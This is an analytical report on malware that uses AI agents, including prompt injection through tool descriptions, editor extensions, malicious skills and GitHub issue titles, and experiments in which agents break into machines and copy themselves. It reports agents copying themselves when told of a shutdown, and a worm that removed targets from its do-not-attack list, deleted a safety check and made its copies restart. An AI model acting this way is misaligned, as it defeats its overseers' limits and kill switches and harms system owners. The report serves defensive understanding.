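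Coding agents gave these worms a new way to start. On 8 July 2026, npm stopped running packages' installation scripts by default, which closed the route that nearly all Shai-Hulud 2.0 infections had taken. *Shai-Hulud's New Frontier* (Yassin and Rapoport, 2026) describes a new version that, within a month, had moved into the settings files of code editors and AI agents. It ran when a developer opened an infected project or began a session with an agent. The agent's harness starts the malicious code without any decision by the model, so training models to refuse harmful requests would not have stopped the worm. A code editor could also start it, so the worm did not strictly need an agent.

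In October a compromised version of the npm package Tensorlake targeted Claude settings and cloud credentials. Cross (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*, warns that it also checked whether the victim had cancelled a stolen GitHub token and, if so, deleted the user's home folder. Responders normally cancel stolen credentials before cleaning the machine, which in this case would have destroyed the victim's files. The worm's packages also had valid provenance records, so defenders could no longer rely on a missing record to reveal an attack, as it had with Nx.

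In two other cases from early 2026, the malware gave the victim's agent more of the work. SANDWORM_MODE, a worm that the security company Socket described in February, came in 19 npm packages. It added a false tool to the settings of several AI coding assistants, including Claude Desktop and Cursor. The tool's description contained instructions for the assistant to read the owner's passwords and keys and hand them over without mentioning it. The worm's fixed code did all of the spreading and stole many of the same credentials, along with keys for nine model providers, so the assistants were a second route to data the worm was already taking. But if someone removed the package and overlooked the altered settings, the false tool could go on collecting credentials that the owner added later.

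CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) shows how hard this activity is to distinguish from ordinary work. The company's engineers checked whether their security software could detect 14 things the worm did. Nine produced a usable signal, but only two were distinctive enough to justify an alert to customers, because AI assistants also run commands and edit settings, and build systems publish packages and change code thousands of times a day. The alerts that worked were triggered when an unusual program touched a file that few programs have reason to touch. Much of the difficulty comes from automated software development in general, and it also helped the earlier Shai-Hulud worms, which didn't use an agent.

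The second case relied almost entirely on agents. In late February 2026, attackers altered an editor extension for Trivy, a popular security scanner. The altered extension was designed to use coding agents on the machine to collect sensitive information and send it out, according to *CVE-2026-28353 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Aviatrix, a network security company, lists five agents that the extension tried to use: Claude, Codex, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and Kiro.

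The extension was available for about 34 hours. Its second version told agents to post what they found in a GitHub repository with a specific name. Robert, who blogged about the incident, reported that no public repository by that name existed, which suggests that the second version failed or that very few people with a working agent installed it. The missing repository is weaker evidence about the first version, which told agents to send the data by any channel they could, so a theft might have left no public trace. The attack as built needed an agent, but an attacker who controlled the extension could instead have used an ordinary credential stealer, which had worked on thousands of machines in the Shai-Hulud outbreaks.

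### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

An attacker can also get the owner to install a malicious add-on to the agent, such as a skill from OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub. A skill is mostly written instructions, which the agent follows with all of its own permissions. Unit 42 notes that nothing separates the skill from the agent, so a malicious skill can act through any account where the agent is logged in. The AgentWorm experiments used skills to spread injected text, but the skills criminals published were mostly designed to steal passwords or money.

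Koi Security examined 2,857 skills early in 2026 and found 341 malicious ones, about 12% (The Hacker News, 2026). Of these, 335 told users to install a supposedly required program that was in fact Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords and other data from Macs. Other counts vary widely. The security company Bitdefender judged about 17% of the skills it analysed to be malicious, while *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, found 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556, or about 2%. A later count by the Chinese security company Antiy, reported in SC Media's *Massive OpenClaw supply chain attack floods OpenClaw with malicious skills*, reached 1,184. The auditors looked at different skills at different times and probably used different definitions, so none of these percentages is a good estimate of the risk for a typical user. They also count malicious skills whether or not anyone installed them.

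In this first wave, the agent was useful only at the start, when it read the instruction to fetch the extra program and either ran it or passed the request on to its owner. After that, Atomic Stealer worked as it would on any Mac. The attack did not depend on agents, since criminals have long used fake installation steps to fool people directly. But an agent that follows the steps by itself removes the moment when a person might become suspicious.

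ClawHub responded by scanning skills before users could download them. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked. Three resembled those in the first wave. After Unit 42 reported all five, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts responsible.

The other two contained no password stealer and made money from what the agent did for its owner. One offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Before the agent answered any question, the skill fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and instructed the agent to recommend them through links that paid the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list, and so the advice, after a user had checked and installed the skill. Dishonest comparison websites do something similar, but here the recommendation came from the user's own assistant.

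The last skill, called letssendit, had agents pay cryptocurrency into a wallet that the publisher controlled. Once enough agents had joined, the publisher could buy a new digital token at its lowest price, before the agents received any. The token then went on public sale, where outsiders could mistake the agents' coordinated buying for real demand and push up the price at which the publisher could sell. Unit 42 does not say how much money the scheme took. This scheme depended on agents more than the other cases did, because it needed many agents that could access their owners' money and act together without asking the owners each time.

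## Malware that installs an agent relying on a hosted model

Malware can also bring its own agent, so it does not need the victim to have one installed. The lightest version puts only a harness on the machine and uses a model on a provider's servers.

### A small program and a rented model

Malware that relies on a hosted model can be small because the model runs on another machine. The research program PromptLock was about 10 megabytes, while a model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about a terabyte, roughly 100,000 times as much. The victim's machine does not need a graphics processor, and the attacker can use a far stronger model than an ordinary computer could run.

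The attacker depends on a provider at every step. The harness needs a working connection and a valid account, and somebody has to pay for the inference. The model may refuse a request. The provider may keep a record of what the account sent, and can close the account. If many copies of the malware share one account, closing it cuts them all off from the model. Closing the account would resemble WannaCry's kill switch, except that any fixed code in the malware keeps running.

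The provider's control matters less when malware needs the model only briefly. Malware that needs two answers from a model may finish before anyone notices it. A worm that needs the model on every hop has to keep sending requests for as long as it spreads, and any request could fail, be refused or attract attention.

### LameHug and PROMPTFLUX

The best-documented case in real use is PROMPTSTEAL, the program that posed as an image generator. Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, calls it LameHug, and MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, treats both names as the same malware. According to CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), the team learned on 10 July 2025 of emails to government bodies that appeared to come from a ministry official. The attackers had sent them from a compromised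 account with the program attached, disguised as a document. CERT-UA linked the campaign to APT28 with moderate confidence.

LameHug used the model only to turn written descriptions of what to collect into Windows commands, and fixed code did the rest. An ordinary script could have contained the same commands, so the model added little or nothing to what LameHug could steal. Generating the commands as the program runs does make it harder to recognise by matching it against known malicious code, according to Cato Networks' *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research* (2025). But the file had to contain the descriptions, and the company's analysts recovered them.

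Google counted LameHug as a live operation, while Cato Networks judged it a test of a new technique because the code was simple and made no serious attempt to hide its use of AI. Both can be right, since a state group can test a technique on real targets. It is unclear how much the attackers gained. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a statement from SSSCIP, the Ukrainian agency that oversees CERT-UA, gives no figures for infected computers or stolen documents.

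PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in June 2025, was designed to have a model rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Fixed code, rather than the model, determined what the malware did to a victim. It displayed a decoy installer and tried to copy the program to removable drives and shared network folders. One version was meant to have Google's Gemini model rewrite the entire program every hour, and any of those rewrites could have broken it.

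Google Threat Intelligence Group found that PROMPTFLUX, in its state at the time, could not compromise a device or network. In the version Google described most fully, the developer had switched off the function for replacing the malware's old code with new code. The malware also capped its requests to Gemini. Google concluded that someone was still developing or testing it. Like LameHug, PROMPTFLUX was not an agent, because it never used the outcome of one action to choose the next.

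### Account keys as a weakness

PROMPTFLUX's code contained its account key, which identifies the customer to the provider. Google both investigated the malware and provided the model it used, so it could disable the accounts and other resources behind it. Google also used what it learned to train Gemini to refuse requests like the malware's.

SentinelOne looked for unreported malware in a year of files from VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. It found more than 7,000 files that contained AI account keys. Most were harmless programs whose developers had left a key in by mistake, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. To find the malicious ones, SentinelOne also searched for stored prompts and used a language model to judge what the prompts were for.

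SentinelOne researchers also found MalTerminal, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control. SentinelOne thinks it may be the earliest known malware with a built-in link to a language model. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used MalTerminal in an attack, and it may have been a demonstration or a tool for security testing. LameHug could therefore still be the first known case in live use.

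Stolen accounts make it harder for a provider to cut off malware. Google thinks LameHug used stolen access tokens for Hugging Face, the service that gave it access to the model. According to Cato Networks, there were about 270 tokens. Cancelling one would have left the others working, and each cancellation would also have affected a legitimate customer. But the text of LameHug's requests was fixed, so a provider that kept logs could have found the other tokens by searching for that text.

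The victim's organisation may see less than the provider. Many companies use hosted models every day, so a connection to one is not suspicious in itself. It stands out more when it comes from a machine where AI use is not expected, such as a payroll server, or goes to a provider the company does not use.

### PromptLock, where the model made most of the decisions

In August 2025 ESET (2025), a Slovak security company, announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. ESET had seen samples only on VirusTotal, never in an attack, and suspected that the program was a demonstration. By 3 September, researchers whose prototype closely resembled the samples had contacted ESET. NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, confirmed in *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* that the program came from the school.

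*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes how PromptLock worked. A harness of fixed code took the attack through four stages: examining the machine, finding valuable files, attacking them and writing a ransom note. The model made most of the decisions within each stage. It wrote the code, judged which files were sensitive, decided whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and composed the note. If the model's code failed, the harness returned the result so that the model could correct the code. PromptLock was therefore an agent, although it could not change the order of the stages.

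The researchers tested it on a personal computer, a company server and a small industrial controller. For each they prepared ten collections of files, with ten sensitive files hidden among hundreds of ordinary ones. They used two open-weight models from OpenAI, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Both ran on separate hardware, so the victim machines needed only a connection to them.

| Result | Larger model | Smaller model |
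|---|---|---|
| Sensitive files correctly identified | 69% | 63% |
| Runs that extracted the files' contents | 23% | 93% |
| Runs that stole files from the personal computer | 70% | 50% |
| Runs that encrypted files on the server | 90% | 80% |
| Runs that destroyed files on the controller | 100% | 90% |

The larger model did badly at extracting file contents because it often refused requests for private data. The refusals did not stop the attack because the fixed code went on to the next stage. In one run recorded in detail, the model refused to extract anything, but the program still encrypted nine of the ten sensitive files. The only loss to the attacker was that the ransom note did not mention what the files contained.

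Each request to the model covered only one step of the attack. A provider that looks at all of an account's recent requests together would be more likely to recognise ransomware than a model that processes them one at a time.

In the table, a run counts as a success if the program did something harmful, even if it wasn't what the researchers had specified. The larger model always wrote the encryption correctly, but the smaller one did so in only one of the eight runs in which it encrypted files. Most of its errors were minor, but Raz and colleagues warn that in rare cases such an error could make the files unrecoverable. A victim who paid the ransom might then get nothing back.

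The researchers estimate that a complete run would have cost about $0.70 at a commercial model's prices. They avoided commercial providers, partly because they expected the providers to block the requests and suspend the account. The estimate therefore assumes access they did not expect to keep. The experiment shows that a model can carry out most of a ransomware attack on one machine if no provider intervenes, but it gives little evidence of how long a commercial account would last.

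The test also started with PromptLock already on the machine, and did not require it to gain extra permissions, spread to other machines or negotiate a payment. Its program does not work outside the laboratory, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*.

PromptLock attacked only files that looked valuable, so it did not cause the burst of disk activity that security software often uses to recognise ransomware. Raz and colleagues recommend that defenders instead monitor access to sensitive files, plant decoy files that no legitimate program would open, and control which model providers a machine can contact.

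### Palisade's agent on a USB device

In September 2025, Palisade Research, a group that tests what AI agents can do in cyberattacks, presented an agent that also moved between machines. Someone plugged a USB device into a computer, and the device installed the agent. The agent then examined its surroundings, stole data and spread to other machines without further human help. One engineer built it in a week, and each use cost less than a dollar.

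The device was the fixed part of the test. A person had to plug it in to give the agent its first foothold, and everything after that ran without an operator. Palisade presented the test as a demonstration of feasibility, so it does not show how often such an agent would succeed on a defended network. Having to plug in a device limits how many places an attacker could start from, though this would matter less to a spy interested in one particular office.

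A week later, Palisade reported that an agent using OpenAI's o3 model had broken into three connected machines in a simulated company network, ending with the most protected server, and had taken sensitive data from it. The two tests suggest that by late 2025 hosted models could handle much of the work that follows a break-in.

### The Cline incident

In February 2026 an attacker installed an agent on a large number of machines, but the agent never did anything. Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers can install from npm, the registry involved in the Nx and Shai-Hulud attacks. On 17 February someone used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the only change besides the version number was an added installation step that installed another agent, OpenClaw.

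The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. Developers and automated systems downloaded it about 4,000 times, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026). Some downloads may have been automated scans or repeat installations, so 4,000 is not a count of affected people.

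Security companies disagreed about how dangerous this was. Likhith called OpenClaw exceptionally valuable for an attacker to install, because it can run commands, read stored passwords and keep running in the background after a restart. But Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, pointed out that the package never started OpenClaw's background service, and thought the incident had "more the character of a prank". Likhith also mentioned a serious flaw in OpenClaw versions released before late January, but the added step installed the latest version, so the flaw probably did not apply.

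Plate's assessment fits the facts better. The attacker had supplied neither a model account nor instructions, so these machines received a harness with no model attached. No model made any decisions on them, and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken data. The incident does show that delivery can be easy, because an attacker who controls a popular package can put a well-known, legitimate agent on thousands of machines with one extra step, and antivirus software is unlikely to flag it. Nobody has established who was responsible or what they wanted.

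An agent played a larger part in exposing the publishing token. In December 2025, Cline set up Claude to read and sort the problem reports people post on GitHub. Anyone could post a report, and Claude could run commands while reading it, so an attacker could take control of the process by putting a prompt injection in a report's title. From there, the attacker could reach the system that published new releases, along with its tokens.

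The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act on the report until he published it on 9 February, then removed the automated process within 30 minutes. It also tried to cancel the exposed tokens but deleted the wrong one for npm, and a management page wrongly showed no active tokens. The attacker used the surviving token eight days later.

As with Nx, the false release had no provenance record. But npm accepted it, because Cline had not disabled the older method of publishing with a token. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, noticed the missing record and flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline has since disabled token publishing, and no longer lets an AI system that can run commands read reports from strangers.

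### Personality self-replicators

The cases so far all began with a person who released malware or ran a test. An essay published in early 2026, in response to OpenClaw's sudden popularity, discussed whether an agent could begin to spread outside anyone's control. It called such agents "personality self-replicators".

The only parts unique to an OpenClaw agent are a few text files that hold its identity, instructions and memories, which the essay put at about 50 kilobytes in total. The harness is free to download, and the model runs at a provider. An agent could therefore copy itself by putting its files on another server and starting the harness there, without access to any model's weights. Models available at the time could easily do both steps, according to the essay.

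A copy also needs somewhere to run and a way to pay for inference. Some hosting is free, and some owners give their agents access to a payment card. Agents might also earn money from small online jobs, ask for donations or run scams. People have already experimented with agents that cover their own costs. Many of these experiments failed, but some succeeded.

Selection could then make the agents better at spreading. An agent can edit its own files, so copies would gradually diverge. Those that lasted longer or copied themselves more often would become more common, even if nobody intended it. Unlike a computer virus, each agent could also work out how to get past an obstacle. The author expected harms like those of viruses, such as fraud, spam and wasted computing power, and did not consider the agents a likely threat to humanity's survival.

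The author put the chance of serious harm from such agents in 2026 at below 20%, and expected to keep revising the figure. The estimate excluded scams that people start deliberately, so it mainly covers agents that escape control and does not measure the risk from an attacker who builds such an agent on purpose. A reader thought there was an even chance of seeing self-replicators by the end of the year, which is a weaker prediction because self-replicators could appear without doing much damage.

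### Replies about cost, passivity and shutdown

Several readers doubted that agents could keep this up. One argued that an effective agent was expensive to run because it needed one of the best models and long inputs, and doubted that scams could pay for many agents. An agent that earns just enough to pay for its own inference cannot also pay for copies, so it does not spread. An agent could avoid paying by using stolen accounts, but their owners would receive the bills and might investigate.

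The same reader found OpenClaw too passive to be dangerous, because it kept stopping to ask for permission even on tasks it had been given. That was a reasonable observation in early 2026, but passivity is no longer a dependable limit. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems through many thousands of separate actions, Scientific American reported.

Other readers pointed to practical obstacles. Agents have to open accounts for email, servers and models, and many websites use tests to keep automated programs out. One reader expected a long period of failed attempts, which would give defenders time to study the problem. There was also little evidence that such agents had anywhere to hide. The essay mentioned Moltbunker, a project that claimed to let agents run on a network with no central operator, but described it as a suspected cryptocurrency scam. A reader who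 looked into it found no working demonstration.

The strongest limit was dependence on a provider, which applies to all malware of this kind. The author thought that only a few companies offered models good enough for long tasks, which gave those companies a powerful way to intervene. But they first have to find the agents among the tens of trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) that providers handle each day, and a self-replicator's requests may look like those of any other automated customer. LameHug's fixed requests would have been far easier to find than those of an agent that writes its own.

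A provider can also act only against accounts on its own service. An agent that loses access to one model could switch to another company's with little or no change to its text files. Several providers would then have to share what they knew about the agent, including the addresses it used and how it paid. The author expected shutdown to range from simple to very difficult, and to be hardest for agents that had switched to an open-weight model. There may then be no provider involved, which is also the main attraction of malware that carries its own model.

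## Malware that carries its own model

Malware can avoid depending on a provider by carrying a model's weights and running them on the machines it infects. Two laboratory experiments, published in May and June 2026, tested whether agents using open-weight models could break into other machines and set up working copies of themselves. Agents did so in both experiments, but only on machines that the researchers had made vulnerable and left undefended.

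### What the attacker gains and pays

When the model runs on a machine the attacker controls, no provider can block requests to it or close the attacker's account. The model may still refuse some requests, because its developer trained it to, but an attacker can undo that by training the model further.

The attacker also stops paying for inference, because the victims supply the hardware and electricity. Guan and colleagues, who ran the June experiment, put the attacker's cost for each further infection at zero. That figure excludes the work of building the malware and the machines that run the model before the worm has taken over suitable hardware.

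A hosting company can still switch off an infected server that it rents out, and any owner can disconnect an infected machine. But they have to find the copies first, and shutting down one copy does not affect others that have their own models.

The main drawback is size. In the May experiment, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), agents copied a model of about 119 gigabytes. That is roughly 12,000 times the size of PromptLock, whose model stayed on another machine. The copied model ran on two data-centre graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Smaller models in the same experiment needed only one such processor, which costs about $1 to $2 an hour to rent.

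The model that Guan and colleagues used also needs a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. They estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre processors in four years, most of them with enough memory, but Air and colleagues think that only a small share of internet-facing servers have a suitable one. An ordinary office might have none. The next chapter considers whether cheap household devices could be used instead.

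In the June design, only machines with a graphics processor need to run the model, and they answer requests from infected machines without one. According to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), the worm cannot operate until it finds a more powerful machine, but it can then attack laptops, printers and cameras on the same network. This extends the worm's reach but also gives defenders a target, because the worm on an infected printer can no longer plan anything if the printer loses contact with every machine running the model.

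### The Fudan studies: copying with permission

To spread with its own model, malware has to break into a machine and then get the model running there. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested only the second step, by giving agents access to the new machine. They reported that agents built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, copied themselves in five and nine of ten trials, respectively.

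In a larger study in March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues tested 32 models ten times each, and 11 copied themselves at least once. Each agent received a login for a service that supplied a new machine with a graphics processor. It had to move its files there, install the necessary software, and start both the model and the harness. The researchers left some of that software off the installation list, so the agent had to work out what was missing. A trial succeeded if the new model and the new agent both responded.

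Larger models generally did better, but a model with 32 billion parameters matched one with 123 billion for the highest success rate, 70%. For models with about 14 billion parameters, the paper gives a success rate of 10% in one place and 30% (three of ten trials) in another, possibly because it covers two models of that size.

Other evaluations from that period were less alarming. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks that Black and colleagues published in 2025, found that five leading models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they could do many parts of it. The two results are compatible because *RepliBench* also covered obtaining computing resources and stealing a model's weights, whereas the Fudan agents already had their own weights and a login for the new machine.

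The Fudan studies therefore show that by 2025 an open-weight model could do the installation work, but not that it could take over a machine whose owner had not let it in. Pan and colleagues also describe cases that concern propensity rather than capability, in which an agent learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself without being told to.

### Palisade's break-in test

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, the group that built the USB agent, ran a test that also required breaking into the target machine. An agent on one machine had to attack a web application on another, find login details there, take control of that machine, and install a working copy of a model and its harness. The team ran more than 1,000 trials with several models and measured progress by eight milestones.

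| Milestone | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-122B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the web application | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| 2. Obtain login details | 58% | 72% | 97% |
| 3. Log in to the machine | 58% | 66% | 97% |
| 4. Gain full control of it | 58% | 64% | 97% |
| 5. Find the model's files | 56% | 26% | 97% |
| 6. Get the weights onto the machine | 56% | 19% | 97% |
| 7. Start the model | 33% | 19% | 94% |
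| 8. Get a response from the copy | 33% | 19% | 81% |

The numbers in the Qwen names are the models' sizes in billions of parameters. The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task, and they cover only the first hop.

The targets were deliberately easy. Air and colleagues wrote each web application themselves, gave it one simple flaw, and left out firewalls, monitoring and limits on repeated attempts. Each application also contained login details for the machine it ran on, which they say is rare in practice. They told the agent which target to attack but not what its flaw was. Every target had a graphics processor and enough disk space for the model.

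The two Qwen models failed at different points. The larger one gained full control in 30 of 47 runs. It then had to start a second agent to do the copying, and that agent found the model's files in only 12 runs. The smaller one got the weights onto the target in 27 of 48 runs but started the model in only 16. The smaller model's higher final success rate could be due to chance, because each model had fewer than 50 runs. The smaller model is also newer and used a different harness, so the result does not show that smaller models are better at this task.

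### What the 81% figure measures

Claude Opus 4.6 had by far the highest success rate, but the researchers had it install Qwen3.5-122B rather than itself, because its own weights are on Anthropic's servers, where the agent cannot reach them. Any further attack by the new copy would depend on Qwen's abilities. An attacker could use a strong hosted model for the first break-in and leave an independent open-weight model behind, but the worm could not keep spreading at Opus's 81% success rate.

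The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that a public simulator built by Palisade, using the results for Opus, projected 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and Palisade calls the result an upper limit. The simulator also appears to assume that every copy performs as well as Opus, but the copies in the experiment did not.

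Leaving out refusals also raises the figures. If refusals counted as failures, the rates would be 27% for Qwen3.6-27B, 7% for Qwen3.5-122B and 72% for Opus 4.6. The higher rates are more useful for judging an open-weight model, because an attacker can try again or retrain the model without any provider noticing. They are less useful for Opus, since a series of refused requests could lead Anthropic to investigate the account.

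Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.5, released that November, in 16%. Both gained full control of the target every time they accepted the task, but usually failed to get the model running. Most of the improvement in Opus 4.6 therefore came from better installation, which is ordinary engineering work that developers want their models to do well. OpenAI's models also improved, from no successes in 47 runs for GPT-5 to 12 in 36 for GPT-5.4.

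Open-weight models showed a similar change over a shorter period. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy in 25 runs, while its successor of the same size did so in 4 of 31.

### Later hops and a run across four machines

The researchers then tested whether a copy could make another copy. They saved the state of a machine that Qwen3.5-122B had successfully infected, and started new attacks from it against a target with a different flaw. The model produced a working copy in 9% of these second-hop runs and 6% of third-hop runs, again leaving out refusals, compared with 19% of first-hop runs.

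The model gained full control of the target in about 95% of runs at the second and third hops, compared with 64% at the first. The failures came after the break-in, when the model had to start the second agent, transfer the weights and get the new model to respond. Runs at the later hops also had to meet a slightly stricter standard, because the last milestone included starting the agent for the next hop.

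Each of these rates is conditional on the previous hop succeeding, so the chance that every hop succeeds is much lower than any single rate.

One run completed a full chain outside this arrangement. The team rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single instruction. The agent broke into the second machine, installed its model and harness there, and started a copy that did the same to the third, and that copy's successor attacked the fourth. The chain made these three hops in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, using a different flaw each time. The researchers then stopped the experiment, though the last copy was working and could have continued.

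This run shows that a chain is possible, but one success is not enough to estimate how often it would work. The researchers had set up each machine so that the next target appeared under the same name. A real worm would have to find its own targets, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to this kind of spread is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with graphics processors.

The four machines came from three hosting companies, any of which could have ended the chain by switching off its machine before the next hop. Once all the copies were running, the companies would have had to act separately and in different countries to stop them. The Decoder reported that Palisade called this a jurisdictional nightmare.

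Some copies depended more on outside services than the design suggests. In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, without being told to, instead of copying them from the first machine. This avoids a large transfer between the two machines, but it works only if the target can reach a public download site.

### The Toronto worm

In the June experiment, Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto and three other institutions used more varied targets. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smaller devices such as cameras and printers. Some ran Linux and others ran Windows. Each had at least one known weakness, either an unpatched software flaw or a mistake such as a reused password.

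In each of 15 runs, the researchers released the worm from one machine and let it operate for seven days without help. The worm had no information about the network's layout or weaknesses. It used an open-weight model from 2025 that the researchers had not trained further. They have not named the model, and they withheld much of the harness's design so that others could not easily rebuild it.

| Stage reached | Average per run | Share of 33 machines | Share of previous stage |
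|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness correctly identified | 31.3 | 95% | not applicable |
| Full control gained | 23.1 | 70% | 74% |
| Copy of the worm running | 20.4 | 62% | 88% |

The paper reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70%. The published figure matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the share of correctly identified weaknesses that the worm exploited. The Hacker News (2026) describes it as a share of the machines the worm "actively targeted", which is closer to correct. The 62% figure for running copies is a share of all 33 machines. The researchers misconfigured one machine in ten of the runs, so the worm could not have exploited it in those runs, but correcting for this would raise the 70% by only about one percentage point.

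The longest chain in each run averaged about five hops, and the longest overall was seven. The worm took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. WannaCry, which used a fixed exploit, reached far more machines in less than a day.

### Why single attempts often failed

The worm correctly identified the weakness in 82% of its attempts to attack a machine. The paper gives a success rate of 44% for exploitation, but its counts for individual machines add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or about 34%. The 44% probably leaves out attempts in which the worm misidentified the weakness.

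In two-thirds of the failures at this stage, the model chose a suitable method but made a mistake in the attack code, such as a misplaced quotation mark. In another quarter, it identified the kind of weakness but could not find the affected part of the machine. Web applications and Windows machines were harder for it than Linux services.

The worm still reached most of the network because when one copy failed, another could attack the same machine later, possibly with a different approach. But retrying rarely worked on two of the machines, where about 100 attempts in total produced only one success on each.

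These limits are partly due to the model's age and size. A newer model that writes better code would probably make fewer of the most common mistakes, and Palisade's results suggest that open-weight models are improving at related tasks. The experiment cannot show how much faster a better model would spread, or whether it would defeat the two most resistant machines.

### Flaws newer than the model

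The three flaws newer than the worm's model became public in April and May 2026, and each was on a separate machine. The worm received published information about them while it was running and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%).

For two of the three machines, the information included attack instructions that other people had published. The worm had to apply them to the particular machine and deal with whatever went wrong. It succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts on those two machines and in 13 of 27 on the third. The test did not measure whether the worm could discover new flaws.

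Human attackers can already exploit a flaw very soon after it becomes public. The Hacker News reports that someone was exploiting one of the three flaws 9 hours and 41 minutes after its disclosure. An AI worm could add scale by trying each newly published flaw on every machine it can reach.

### The shared pool of model servers

In the main runs, the Toronto worm did not carry its model from machine to machine. The researchers had only 30 graphics processors for 15 simultaneous runs, so they put the processors in a shared pool outside the simulated network. When the worm infected one of the five machines that were supposed to have a graphics processor, it started new copies there but did not install a model.

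Guan and colleagues tested installation separately. They gave the worm full access to each of the five machines, this time with real graphics processors. In 68.8% of 32 attempts, the worm got the model running and started a copy of itself that used it. Starting a copy that relied on a model running elsewhere worked in 93.8% of attempts.

The researchers argue that the shared pool did not inflate the worm's overall spread, because a copy that fails to install a model can use one that is already running. They accept that the pool may have made the spread look faster. Their argument holds only if the worm has a reliable model from the start and stays connected to it. The main runs guaranteed this, but a real worm would have to depend on machines it had already taken over or on the attacker's own servers.

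Guan and colleagues also say that the worm has no single point that defenders could remove to stop it, because infected machines share the work of running the model. The main runs did not test this claim, since every request went back through the first infected machine to the pool. Disconnecting that machine would have cut all the copies off from their model. The claim may be correct for a worm that has installed several models of its own.

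### What the worm did without instructions

The researchers counted infections by checking each machine separately for signs of a break-in and a running copy of the worm. This makes the main results more trustworthy than if they had relied on the worm's own records, because the worm could edit its own code.

The worm edited its own code several times. The researchers had given it a list of machines it must not attack, and it sometimes removed a machine from the list before attacking it. It also removed a safety check that was preventing some copies from starting. The main barriers were outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not change them, and nothing escaped.

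This makes a built-in kill switch less dependable. WannaCry could not alter its kill switch, but an agent might treat one as an obstacle and remove it, even if its author meant it to stay. In two runs, the worm also set a copy to restart after someone stopped it, so ending the running program alone would not have removed the infection.

The worm spread fastest in a run that the researchers left out of their results. They had mistakenly packaged the test network's administrator passwords with the worm, which found them, shared them among its copies and quickly took over much of the network. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave. Valid passwords let the worm skip the step at which it most often failed. NotPetya also spread mainly with stolen login details.

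### How the two experiments fit together

Each experiment tested something that the other left out.

| | Palisade, May 2026 | Toronto, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Web applications with one simple flaw | 33 machines with varied weaknesses |
| Finding a target | Researchers named it | Worm searched the network |
| Model installed at each hop | Yes | No, tested separately |
| Active defences | None | None |
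| Longest chain | 3 hops | 7 hops |

Palisade showed that an agent could copy its model to a new machine and attack again from there. The Toronto team showed that an agent could navigate an unfamiliar network and exploit many kinds of weakness. Neither team ran a worm that found its own targets and installed its own model over several hops, though it is reasonable to expect that someone could build one. A worm that had to do both could succeed much less often than one that did either alone, particularly in a network with few suitable graphics processors.

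### Criticism of the test environments

The most common objection is that both networks were too easy to attack. In Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, called the Toronto worm "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment". He said the study showed that the approach was possible, but not that it would work reliably against even a minimally defended company. Every machine had a weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall.

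Guan and colleagues agree with much of this in their paper. They describe the density of weak machines as artificial and say they did not test whether the worm could find rare targets or survive active defenders. On their laboratory's website, they call the network a worst case because every machine could reach every other, and say that even basic separation would substantially limit the worm. But they argue that most real attacks use known flaws and configuration mistakes, the kinds of weakness they tested.

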